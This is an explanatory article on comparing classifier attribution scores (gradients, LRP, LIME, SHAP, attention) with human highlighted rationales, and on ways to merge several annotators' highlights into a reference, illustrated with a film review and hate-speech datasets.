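# Comparing model attribution scores with human word-level rationales

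## What is compared, and the steps of the comparison

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes. It may label a film review positive or negative, or a short biography as that of a nurse or a surgeon. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's millions of weights why it labeled a particular review positive. Researchers therefore compute explanations of single decisions, often by giving each piece of the text a score for its influence on the output. People can explain the same label by highlighting the words they consider evidence for it. Comparing the scores with the highlights is now a routine test in natural language processing.

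The test can catch classifiers that reach the right label from the wrong words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives the example of an argument classifier that overfits to the vocabulary of particular topics and misses the general structure of an argument. Its accuracy may look fine on familiar topics, but comparing its attribution scores with the words that people marked can reveal the problem.

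### Scores from the classifier

For each text, the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. An attribution method explains one number from this output, usually the logit or the probability of the predicted class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, includes the choice of number in the first item of its checklist of what a study should report. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) also explains the difference between two logits, to show why the network classifies a biography as a nurse's rather than a physician's.

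The network receives text as sub-word tokens rather than words. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are often kept whole, and long or rare words are often split into fragments. The network then represents each token by an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in the standard version of BERT, a language model from 2018).

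An attribution score is a number that represents how much one such piece of the input contributed to the chosen output. In methods with signed scores, a positive score means the piece raised the output, and a negative score means the piece lowered it. The literature uses terms for these scores loosely. For example, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) use relevance, contribution, attribution and importance score as synonyms in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

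### Highlights from people

A human rationale is the set of words that a person highlights as the evidence for a label. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives the example of a positive review whose rationale might be just "great movie". The meaning of a highlight depends on the instructions. Eberle and colleagues told their annotators to select all the words that showed why a person was, say, a dentist, and no generic ones. But DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), whose *ERASER* benchmark combines seven English datasets that include human rationales, note that many of the original annotations justify the label without covering all the evidence for it. In such a dataset, an unmarked word may be one the annotator thought irrelevant or one the annotator did not consider.

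Eberle and colleagues caution that their annotators saw the correct occupation before looking for support, so the highlights show how people justify a given label rather than how they would arrive at it. Eye-tracking or brain recordings might reveal more about how people reach a label.

Take an invented film review of ten words, with the label positive:

> The plot drags but the cinematography is unforgettable and warm

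Annotator A highlights *cinematography*, *unforgettable* and *warm*. Annotator B highlights only *unforgettable* and *warm*, while annotator C highlights the whole phrase "but the cinematography is unforgettable". For the model, a tokeniser splits the ten-word text into thirteen sub-word tokens, and an attribution method gives each token a score for the positive class.

| Word | Sub-word tokens and their scores | A | B | C |
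|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | The .01 | | | |
| plot | plot .04 | | | |
| drags | drags −.25 | | | |
| but | but .12 | | | ✓ |
| the | the .01 | | | ✓ |
| cinematography | cinema .09, tography .08 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| is | is .02 | | | ✓ |
| unforgettable | un .05, forget .20, table .05 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| and | and .01 | | | |
| warm | warm .18 | ✓ | ✓ | |

The negative score of *drags* marks it as evidence against the label. The word *but* has a fairly high score, which makes some sense because it turns the sentence from complaint to praise. It is less clear whether a person would count it as evidence.

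### Families of attribution method

Scores like these can come from several kinds of calculation, and the kind matters for what follows.

Gradient-based methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. The gradient has one number for each entry in the embedding, so a researcher has to reduce it to a single score. The gradient norm is the gradient's overall magnitude, so it is never negative. Gradient×Input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching entry in the embedding and adds the products, so the score can be negative, as it is for *drags*.

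Both look only at the slope at the actual input, and the slope can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $b$ to the actual input $x$ and multiplies by the distance:

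$$s_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\,dt$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the $i$-th input number, $\partial_i F$ is the slope of the output $F$ with respect to that number, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of zeros as the baseline, and 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximate the integral well enough.

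Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. Each neuron receives a share proportional to its contribution in the forward pass, so the total stays the same throughout, apart from bias terms. This proportional rule does not directly apply to the attention and normalisation steps in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) solved this by treating parts of those steps as constants during the explanation, and Eberle and colleagues build on that version. AttnLRP, a variant from 2024, also passes relevance back through the attention weights. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to the earlier form of LRP because its rules depend on how the network is wired, so two networks that give identical outputs for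 every possible input can still receive different scores.

Perturbation-based methods treat the classifier as a black box and change the text. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words from the text, records the classifier's output for each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

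*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. If the words of a text are revealed one at a time, a word's score is the change in the expected output when it appears, averaged over all possible orders. An exact calculation for ten words would need the output for 1,024 subsets, and each further word doubles that number, so in practice SHAP uses a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if its weights are chosen in a particular way. Both methods use texts with missing words, which look unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary sentences.

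Attention-based methods use numbers that the network already computes. An attention layer builds each new representation as a weighted average over the tokens, and a large weight can be read as a sign that a token is important. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading on recurrent networks, an older architecture. For one negative film review, the trained network put much of its weight on *waste*, but they found quite different weights, with the largest on *was*, that left the prediction practically unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this procedure detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them, as if each weight could vary independently. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that attention predicts importance, but noisily. Raw attention weights are also never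 negative and are not specific to any class. Newer work such as *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a model to turn attention patterns into explanations, with human rationales as the training target, so such a model can be expected to agree with people.

A test by Arras and colleagues shows how much the choice of attribution method matters. They asked language models for the singular or plural form of a verb, and checked whether one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. For Llama-3.2-1B, this happened in 88 per cent of cases with AttnLRP, 37 per cent with Gradient×Input and 24 per cent with random scores. The methods do not rank the same way on every model. On the smaller of two BERT models, the plain gradient norm and AttnLRP both reached 78 per cent.

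The same families of methods are still used on much larger systems. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies two LRP variants and a gradient method to 60 failures of language models on realistic benchmarks, and finds that the LRP scores better identify which tokens to change to repair the failure. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a recent LRP variant, RelP, which amounts to Gradient×Input with altered rules for the backward pass. No method has prevailed. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A low overlap with human highlights may therefore reflect the method as much as the classifier.

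### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be judged by its plausibility, which is how far it agrees with what people find convincing, or by its faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many researchers conflated the two, and the distinction has since become standard.

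Overlap with human rationales measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the classifier. Annotators don't see how the classifier works, and their highlights would be the same for any classifier. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy. LIME gave high scores to *Posting*, *Host* and *Re*, which come from the message headers. *Posting* occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier very probably did use it. No sensible annotator would highlight that word, so the explanation scores badly on plausibility even though it seems to be right about the model.

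The reverse case worries Jacovi and Goldberg more. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction, may be worse off than one who sees no explanation. Recent papers measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech, measures plausibility by overlap with human rationales and faithfulness by how much the classifier's confidence changes when words are removed. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) says that similarity to human rationales may still be desirable for some uses, even where the explanation departs somewhat from the network's actual reasoning.

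### The usual recipe

Resck and colleagues describe the comparison as one between two lists of the same length. The explanation method returns a real number for each token, and the human rationale marks each token with a zero or a one. A measure of agreement then takes the two lists and returns a single number.

Real data seldom arrive in that form. The film review above has three human lists where the measure wants one. Its scores belong to thirteen tokens, while its highlights belong to ten words. And the scores are graded, while a highlight is either there or not. The usual recipe deals with these mismatches in order:

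1. Merge the annotators by a majority vote on each word. The words that more than half of them highlighted form the gold rationale, the single reference set.
2. Pool the sub-word scores. Under max-pooling, a word takes the highest score among its tokens.
3. Keep the top *k* words by score as the model's rationale, with *k* equal to the number of words in the gold rationale.

These steps leave two sets of words, which can be compared using any standard measure of overlap. The order of the steps matters because *k* is unknown until the vote is complete, and the words cannot be ranked until the pooling is done. A method that scores whole words from the start, as LIME can, needs no pooling.

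Many papers leave at least one of these steps unstated. Eberle and colleagues list all three and illustrate them with a diagram. They applied the steps to fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, which have 30 to 750 million parameters and are very small by present standards. For each of 100 of the biographies, they collected highlights from three annotators. Each step has alternatives and discards something. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the last step, reducing graded scores to yes or no, removes information, and that comparing the two kinds of data is "not trivial".

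## Merging several annotators' highlights into one gold rationale

Annotators A, B and C highlighted three, two and five words of the same film review. The counts differ partly because the annotators disagreed about the text and partly because they understood the task differently. These causes are hard to separate once the highlights are collected, so the wording of the task matters before any merging begins.

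### What the instructions ask for

Highlights that only have to justify a label can leave out much of the evidence for it. In the movie reviews of the ERASER benchmark, the original highlights cover 7 to 9 per cent of the text. DeYoung and colleagues also asked annotators to mark everything that supported the label, and in a set of 50 reviews these highlights covered 19 per cent. In reports of clinical trials, the same change of instruction raised the share from 1.4 to 4.5 per cent. Using the shorter highlights as the reference penalizes a classifier for relying on evidence the annotators skipped.

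Instructions also differ in whether annotators explain a label they were given or one they chose. Eberle and colleagues gave their annotators the correct occupation. *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2024) used data from an Australian legal charity, where each lawyer read a layperson's description of a problem, chose one or more areas of law from a list of 32, and highlighted the passages behind each choice. Annotators who choose the label probably give highlights closer to their actual reasons, but two of them may be explaining different labels. When the label is given, everyone answers the same question, and that question is more exact if the instructions also name a rival label to argue against. Some annotators may still think the given label is wrong.

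The unit of highlighting varies too. The lawyers had to select at least three words at a time, while highlights in e-SNLI, a dataset described below, average less than two tokens. Longer units include words that nobody would pick alone. Annotator C presumably highlighted *the* and *is* because they were part of a phrase, not because they made the review positive.

A stricter instruction would ask annotators, for each word, whether removing it would lower their confidence in the label. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, five people judging a model's highlights on 40 posts answered a similar question, whether the prediction would probably change without the highlighted words. The advantage of using such a test for highlighting is that annotators judge something close to what perturbation-based methods compute. The test works less well when words are redundant. If either *warm* or *unforgettable*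 is removed from the film review, the other remains, so a strict annotator might mark neither, even though together they provide much of the evidence for the label. Asking about the whole selection at once avoids this problem, but it doesn't produce a separate judgment for each word.

### e-SNLI, HateXplain and HateBRXplain

*e-SNLI* (2018) has about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators saw the two sentences and the label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then used those words to write an explanation in full sentences. According to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of such datasets, half of the highlighted words had to reappear in the explanation with the same spelling. The dataset's creators mainly wanted the written explanations, but they also released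 the highlights and suggested that others might use them to evaluate explanations.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the rules on which sentence annotators could mark:

| Label | Words in the premise | Words in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one | encouraged, not required |
| Contradiction | at least one | at least one |
| Neutral | not allowed | at least one |

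The rule for neutral pairs was meant to stop workers from confusing the premise with the hypothesis, but it also keeps all premise words out of the gold rationales for those pairs. A classifier that does the task properly has to read the premise to find out that it doesn't settle the hypothesis, yet any premise word in the model's rationale counts as an error, however sensible it is.

Annotators also had to focus on the less obvious words and leave out parts that both sentences repeat identically. If both sentences contain *dog*, the match may be good evidence for entailment, but the annotators had reason to leave it unmarked. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), which uses the highlights to judge attention weights, reports that 18 per cent of the words are highlighted.

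For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the post received the majority label. The analysis excluded 919 posts that received three different labels. Workers, not always the same ones, then highlighted words that could justify the majority label, but only if it was hate speech or offensive. Each of these posts has two or three sets of highlights, with an average of about 5.5 highlighted tokens. Posts in the dataset average 23 tokens.

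HateBRXplain is a Portuguese counterpart with 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts marked each comment as offensive or not.

Researchers often report agreement on such highlights as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In the film review, comparing every pair of annotators on every word gives 30 comparisons, of which 10 are disagreements, so $D_o$ is 0.33. The three annotators also made 30 decisions, 10 of them to highlight. $D_e$ is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from those 30 differ, which is 0.46. Alpha is therefore about 0.28, which is low given that the annotators broadly favored the same words.

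*Disagreeing Rationales* reports an alpha of 0.49 for the highlights in HateXplain and 0.62 for those in HateBRXplain. For the labels, alpha is 0.42 in HateXplain and 0.75 in HateBRXplain. HateXplain's English-speaking crowd workers highlighted only the posts that a majority had already judged hateful or offensive, so its two alphas cover different sets of posts and don't show that the workers agreed better on highlights than on labels. A simpler measure also shows higher agreement on highlights in HateBRXplain. The number of words that two annotators both marked, divided by the number that either marked, averages 0.35 in HateXplain and 0.67 in HateBRXplain.

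### Counting votes

The simplest rules count how many annotators marked each word and keep the words that reach a threshold. Only the threshold differs:

- **Majority vote**, the usual choice, needs more than half of the votes. In the film review, *unforgettable* has three, and *cinematography* and *warm* have two each, so the gold rationale has three words.
- **Union** keeps a word if anyone marked it. The gold rationale grows to six words: *but*, *the*, *cinematography*, *is*, *unforgettable* and *warm*.
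- **Intersection** keeps a word only if everyone marked it, which leaves *unforgettable*.

Union and intersection depend heavily on the number of annotators, because each additional person can only add words to the union and only remove words from the intersection. With ten annotators, the union might include half of the review and the intersection might be empty. A majority vote doesn't systematically grow or shrink as annotators are added, so it is the easiest of the three to compare across datasets with different numbers of annotators. It can also be empty, for instance when three people each mark a different word, and researchers then have to drop the text or use another rule.

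### Weighting the annotators

All three rules give each annotator the same weight. The Dawid-Skene algorithm (1979) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. For highlights, it estimates the share $a_j$ of true evidence words that annotator $j$ marks and the share $b_j$ of other words that the same annotator marks. Nobody knows which words are the true evidence, so the algorithm also estimates the probability $q_i$ that each word $i$ is part of it.

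$q_i$ starts as the share of annotators who marked word $i$. Two steps then alternate. In the formulas, $x_{ij}$ is 1 if annotator $j$ marked word $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the average of all the $q_i$.

1. Estimate the annotators from the words:

$$a_j = \frac{\sum_i q_i\,x_{ij}}{\sum_i q_i}, \qquad b_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i)\,x_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-q_i)}$$

2. Estimate the words from the annotators:

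$$\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = \frac{p}{1-p}\prod_j \left(\frac{a_j}{b_j}\right)^{x_{ij}}\left(\frac{1-a_j}{1-b_j}\right)^{1-x_{ij}}$$

When the numbers stop changing, the words with $q_i$ above one half form the gold rationale.

Ten words are far too few to estimate anyone's reliability. But suppose A, B and C had highlighted hundreds of reviews, and the algorithm had estimated that A marks 60 per cent of the evidence words and 15 per cent of the other words, B marks 80 and 5 per cent, and C marks 70 and 30 per cent. Suppose also that one word in five is evidence, so the odds for any word start at 0.25. For *cinematography*, A's mark multiplies the odds by 4, the absence of a mark from B multiplies them by 0.21, and C's mark multiplies them by 2.3. The final odds are 0.49, a probability of about one third, so the word is dropped even though two of the three people marked it. *Warm*, which the more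 careful B marked, is kept with a probability of 0.87.

Govindarajan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice*, tested the Dawid-Skene algorithm on highlighted text. Five crowd workers highlighted the advice in each set of replies from two Reddit forums. The researchers merged the highlights sentence by sentence and compared the results with reference labels they had agreed on among themselves, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. On 203 sentences from the parenting forum, kappa was 0.669 for Dawid-Skene and 0.620 for majority voting, a difference of roughly four sentences. On 110 sentences from the other forum, the figures were 0.681 and 0.680. Govindarajan and colleagues prefer Dawid-Skene, but the gain is small at most, and they measured it on whole sentences rather than single words.

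The formula treats each word as a separate decision, but C marked five words by making one decision about a phrase. An annotator who tends to highlight whole phrases gets a high $b_j$, so the algorithm gives that person's highlights less weight, although the cause may be habit rather than carelessness. The method also assumes that every word has one right answer. Researchers who doubt this for subjective tasks may prefer a soft rationale, which keeps the share of annotators who marked each word.

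### Keeping one person's selection

Any rule that merges highlights word by word can produce a selection that no annotator made. Kurniawan and colleagues illustrate their majority vote with two people who annotate a sentence about a dismissal. One highlights "my complaint against my boss" and the other "complaint against my boss months ago". The vote yields "complaint against my boss", which is coherent but matches neither selection. In other cases, the result is fragments of a phrase that make little sense alone.

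Eberhart, LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Automatically Extracting Subroutine Summary Descriptions from Unstructured Comments*, wanted to avoid this. Their annotators read the comments that programmers write above pieces of code and highlighted one unbroken stretch of up to 12 words as the summary. To score each annotator's selection, they calculated the share of annotators who had made the same decision about each word in the comment, then multiplied these shares together. They used the whole selection with the highest product as the reference.

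In the film review, A agrees with both B and C on five words and disagrees with one of them on each of the other five. A's product is therefore $(2/3)^5$, or 0.13. The products for B and C are 0.07 and 0.01, so A's highlights become the gold rationale.

They are the same three words that the majority vote gives, because agreeing with the majority on a word always gives the largest possible factor. An annotator's selection that matches the majority vote exactly therefore has the highest product. If no selection matches, the rule picks a real one close to the majority vote. The drawback is that the gold rationale keeps the chosen annotator's quirks.

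The method suits tasks where the highlight, like a summary, has to be readable as a unit. It cannot choose between two annotators, because each one's product gets a factor of one half wherever they disagree, so the products are always equal. Eberhart and colleagues had the first author break ties among the experts and broke ties among the crowd workers at random.

### Two annotators and the meaning of "majority"

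Researchers use "majority voting" for two rules that give different results when there are two annotators. A word highlighted by only one of them has exactly 50 per cent of the votes, so keeping words with *at least* 50 per cent gives the union of the highlights, while keeping words with *more than* 50 per cent gives the intersection.

The film review shows how much can depend on this:

| Annotators | At least 50 per cent | More than 50 per cent |
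|---|---|---|
| A and B | cinematography, unforgettable, warm | unforgettable, warm |
| A and C | but, the, cinematography, is, unforgettable, warm | cinematography, unforgettable |
| B and C | but, the, cinematography, is, unforgettable, warm | unforgettable |
| A, B and C | cinematography, unforgettable, warm | cinematography, unforgettable, warm |

With only annotators B and C, the gold rationale has six words if a word needs votes from at least half the annotators, and one word if it needs votes from more than half. A paper could describe either rule as a majority vote. The two rules give the same result with three annotators, but they differ with four, or any even number, whenever the votes on a word split evenly.

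Published work differs on whether to keep a word that exactly half of the annotators highlighted. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to attend to the words that people had highlighted. Their majority vote on HateXplain keeps a word if at least 50 per cent of the annotators selected it. Posts in HateXplain have two or three sets of highlights, so a word needs one vote in some posts, which makes the gold rationale a union, and two votes out of three in others. When merging their lawyers' highlights, Kurniawan and colleagues exclude words with exactly half of the votes. *Disagreeing Rationales* describes a threshold of 0.5, which could mean either rule.

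Readers can sometimes infer from the results which rule a study used. For the movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of two annotators with the majority vote per token. On average, 69 per cent of the tokens that an annotator marked were in the reference (precision), and the annotator had marked 99 per cent of the tokens in the reference (recall). The "majority" was almost certainly the intersection, which would explain the recall close to 100 per cent, since both annotators marked every token in it. If the reference were the union, precision would be 100 per cent, because the union contains every token that either annotator marked. A paper can make its rule clear by stating the inequality and the number of annotators per text.

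### Who counts as a voter

A word's share of the votes also depends on whether the denominator includes annotators who gave another label or highlighted nothing. Eilertsen and colleagues count only those who supplied highlights. If two of the three annotators of a HateXplain post supplied highlights, a word that one of them marked has half of the votes and is kept. With all three annotators in the denominator, that word would have a third of the votes and be dropped, while a word that both marked would still be kept. Changing the denominator here would therefore replace the union of the two highlights with their intersection, just as changing the inequality would.

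The meaning of a blank depends on the task. In the study of code comments, annotators could indicate that a comment had no useful summary, and the experts did so in more than a fifth of their annotations. These blanks were deliberate, so it makes sense to count each one as a vote against every word. In HateXplain, workers did not have to highlight anything in a post they considered normal, so a blank from one of them gives little information about which words are hateful.

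Annotators who chose a different label are harder to handle because their highlights support that other label. Suppose a fourth person, D, labels the film review negative and highlights *plot drags*. If D counts as a voter, *cinematography* and *warm* have only two votes out of four, so a strict majority keeps only *unforgettable*. The union is worse because it would include *plot* and *drags* as evidence that the review is positive. If a gold rationale is supposed to support one label, it seems best to merge only the highlights that annotators gave for that label.

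A HateXplain example in *Disagreeing Rationales* shows the same mixture in real data. Two annotators labeled a post about immigration hate speech, and a third labeled it merely offensive. Only the third highlighted *idiot*, which is a good reason to call a post offensive but a weak one to call it hate speech, yet the union includes it. The word *liberal* has two votes out of three, one of them from the third annotator. Without that annotator, it has one vote out of two, so its inclusion again depends on whether the rule requires at least half the votes or more than half.

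Leaving out dissenters makes the group smaller, often only two people, and more uniform than the group that did the labelling. If the dissenters come from a particular part of the population, the reference omits both their label and their view of the evidence.

### Union against intersection in training

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, which Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens published in November 2025, compares union and intersection directly. They fine-tuned four models on HateXplain with each version of the highlights. BERT and ModernBERT read a text in both directions, while Pythia and GPT-Neo read from left to right. All four have between 110 and 160 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Kamp and colleagues made three measurements:

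- **Sufficiency**, the fall in the label's probability when the model sees only the highlighted words. The fall was smaller with the union for all four models.
- **Learning to find the highlights.** They trained each model to predict which tokens people had highlighted, and compared its score with a baseline that gives every token the more common answer. The models beat the baseline by 13 to 20 per cent with the union and by 4 to 6 per cent with the intersection.
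- **Learning from the highlights.** They trained each classifier with an additional penalty for attention weights that depart from the highlights, and compared its F1 score with that of a classifier trained without the penalty. ModernBERT gained 22 per cent with the union and 14 per cent with the intersection, and Pythia gained 7 and 3 per cent. BERT hardly changed, and GPT-Neo gained 2 per cent with both.

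Kamp and colleagues tentatively conclude that words annotators disagree on help a model, at least for hate speech, and that combining several annotators' highlights is better than using those of one strict annotator.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The union keeps more of the text, so the shortened input is closer to the original. If the highlights covered the whole post, the fall in probability would be zero, whatever their quality. In the second measurement, the baseline scores about 0.86 with the intersection and 0.65 with the union. The intersection's baseline is higher because the intersection contains so few tokens, and this leaves less room for improvement. The gains are similar as a share of the possible improvement, between a quarter and two fifths with either rule.

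In the third measurement, the union's larger gains come from a lower starting point. Classifiers trained without the penalty never use the highlights, so they should score the same in both versions of the dataset. But ModernBERT's F1 without the penalty was 0.50 in the union version and 0.55 in the intersection version, presumably because of random variation between training runs. With the penalty, its F1 was about 0.61 with the union and 0.62 with the intersection, while Pythia's was 0.62 with the union and 0.64 with the intersection.

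Later results don't clearly support the union either. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, classifiers trained with the method of Eilertsen and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.674 with the union and 0.696 with the majority vote on HateXplain, and 0.897 and 0.904 on HateBRXplain. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the small differences mean little.

Even if the union clearly worked best for training, it might still be the wrong reference for evaluation. An extra word is useful in training if it helps the classifier label more posts correctly, and a stray *the* does little harm among thousands of examples. In evaluation, every word in the reference counts as a correct answer, so with the union a classifier would earn credit for *the* and *is* in the film review and lose credit for leaving them out. It would also be circular to choose the reference that models learn most easily and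 then use it to judge how closely they agree with people.

For evaluation, the best way to merge highlights depends mainly on what kind of disagreement a study wants to detect. A model can be criticized more firmly for selecting a word that no annotator marked (outside the union) or missing one that all of them marked (in the intersection) than for departing from a majority of three, where one annotator's change of mind would have removed *cinematography* or *warm*.

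## Keeping annotators' disagreement in the reference

A majority vote on the film review treats *unforgettable*, which all three annotators marked, the same as *cinematography*, which only two marked. It also treats *but*, which one annotator marked, the same as *plot*, which nobody marked. A researcher who thinks these differences matter can keep them and score the model against several annotators at once.

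### Four ways to use everyone's highlights

A soft rationale gives each word the share of annotators who highlighted it. With $m$ annotators, and $x_{ij}$ again 1 for a marked word and 0 otherwise, the share is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} x_{ij}$$

In the film review, the share is 1 for *unforgettable*, 2/3 for *cinematography* and *warm*, 1/3 for *but*, *the* and *is*, and 0 for the other four words. A simple way to score a model's selected words $S$ against these shares is to extend token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so that each word counts as much as its share:

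$$F_{\text{soft}}(S) = \frac{2\sum_{i \in S} r_i}{|S| + \sum_i r_i}$$

If every share is 0 or 1, this score is ordinary token F1. Otherwise, words that every annotator marked add the most to the model's score, and words that only one annotator marked add a little.

Another option is to leave the highlights separate, score the model against each annotator's own set $H_j$, and average the results:

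$$F_{\text{avg}}(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j F_1(S, H_j), \qquad F_1(S, H_j) = \frac{2\,|S \cap H_j|}{|S| + |H_j|}$$

Averaging a selection's F1 scores against each annotator rewards a good compromise. Its precision component matches that of the soft score, because average precision against individual annotators equals the average share of annotators who highlighted each selected word. The two scores differ in recall, since annotators who highlight more words have more influence on a soft rationale, while averaging gives every annotator the same weight. When annotators disagree, no selection can reach an average of 1. The best possible average for the film review is 0.77. For comparison with human performance, the three annotators' F1 scores with each other average 0.53.

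A more lenient option is to keep only the score for the annotator whom the model matches best:

$$F_{\text{best}}(S) = \max_j F_1(S, H_j)$$

This rewards agreement with any one person, which makes sense if a text contains several complete justifications and the model needs only one. But adding annotators can raise the score and never lower it, and a model with unusual attributions can score well by matching a single unusual annotator.

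Finally, a researcher can divide the annotators into groups, for instance by age, and compute the average score $F_g$ for each group $g$ over many texts. The difference between the best- and worst-matched groups, $\max_g F_g - \min_g F_g$, measures how unevenly the model agrees with the groups. A small gap doesn't show that the model agrees well with people, because a model that matches every group equally badly has a gap of zero.

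With max-pooling and $k = 3$, the model's rationale for the film review is *unforgettable*, *warm* and *but*. The table compares it with two other selections:

| Selected words | Majority vote | Soft | Average | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unforgettable, warm, cinematography | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| unforgettable, warm, but | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| unforgettable, warm, plot | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

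The soft and average scores are lower for *plot* than for *but*. Both words are equally wrong under the majority vote. They are also equally wrong under the best match, because annotator B, who marked neither word, is the closest annotator in both cases.

Scoring against the best-matching annotator can be lenient, as the results on the lawyers' highlights show. Kurniawan and colleagues compared a trained BERT model with a program that tags words at random. Against the lawyers' majority vote, the random program had a word-level F1 of 27.2 per cent and the trained model 53.0 per cent. Against the best-matching lawyer, the scores were 42.4 and 57.1 per cent, so the model's lead shrank from 26 points to 15. The random program tags many words, so it probably benefits from being compared with whichever lawyer highlighted the most.

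### HateXplain's soft target

The creators of HateXplain used vote shares to train classifiers. Mathew and colleagues wanted the attention weights to resemble the highlights, and attention weights over a text add up to 1. They therefore averaged the annotators' highlight vectors, which gives the shares $r_i$, and applied a softmax:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{r_k/\tau}}$$

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ concentrates the target more sharply on the words with the most votes. Mathew and colleagues tuned $\tau$ on held-out data. In the film review, a temperature of 1 gives *unforgettable* a weight of 0.18 and each unmarked word 0.07. A temperature of 0.2 gives *unforgettable* 0.66, *cinematography* and *warm* 0.12 each, and each unmarked word less than 0.005. A very low temperature would put nearly all the weight on *unforgettable*, much as taking the intersection would, so a soft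 target can lose almost all of the disagreement.

For posts labeled normal, every word gets the same weight, one divided by the number of words. Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022) note in *Why Is It Hate Speech?* that if annotators highlight almost all of a hateful post, its words also get nearly equal weights, so its target looks much like that of a normal post. Their own method removes this ambiguity by keeping only the words that more than half of the annotators highlighted and giving every word in a normal post a zero, but it also discards the annotators' disagreement.

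Training on the soft target had mixed effects. Mathew and colleagues found that it raised the token F1 of a recurrent network's attention from 0.37 to 0.51 but lowered BERT's from 0.50 to 0.41. This may be partly because they chose the strength of the training penalty for accurate classification rather than for agreement with people.

### Do softer highlights give better explanations?

*Disagreeing Rationales* (May 2026) compared several versions of the highlights as training data. It trained BERT on HateXplain, and BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, on HateBRXplain, using two methods. SRA (Eilertsen and colleagues) penalizes attention weights that differ from the highlights. MRP (Kim and colleagues) hides some of the highlight labels and trains the model to predict them from the context before it learns to classify posts.

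Both methods originally used hard rationales, which come from a majority vote. The new versions used the union, randomly sampled words, all words, or a soft rationale. The soft versions also used soft labels, so if two of three annotators chose hate speech, the training target for that class was 0.67.

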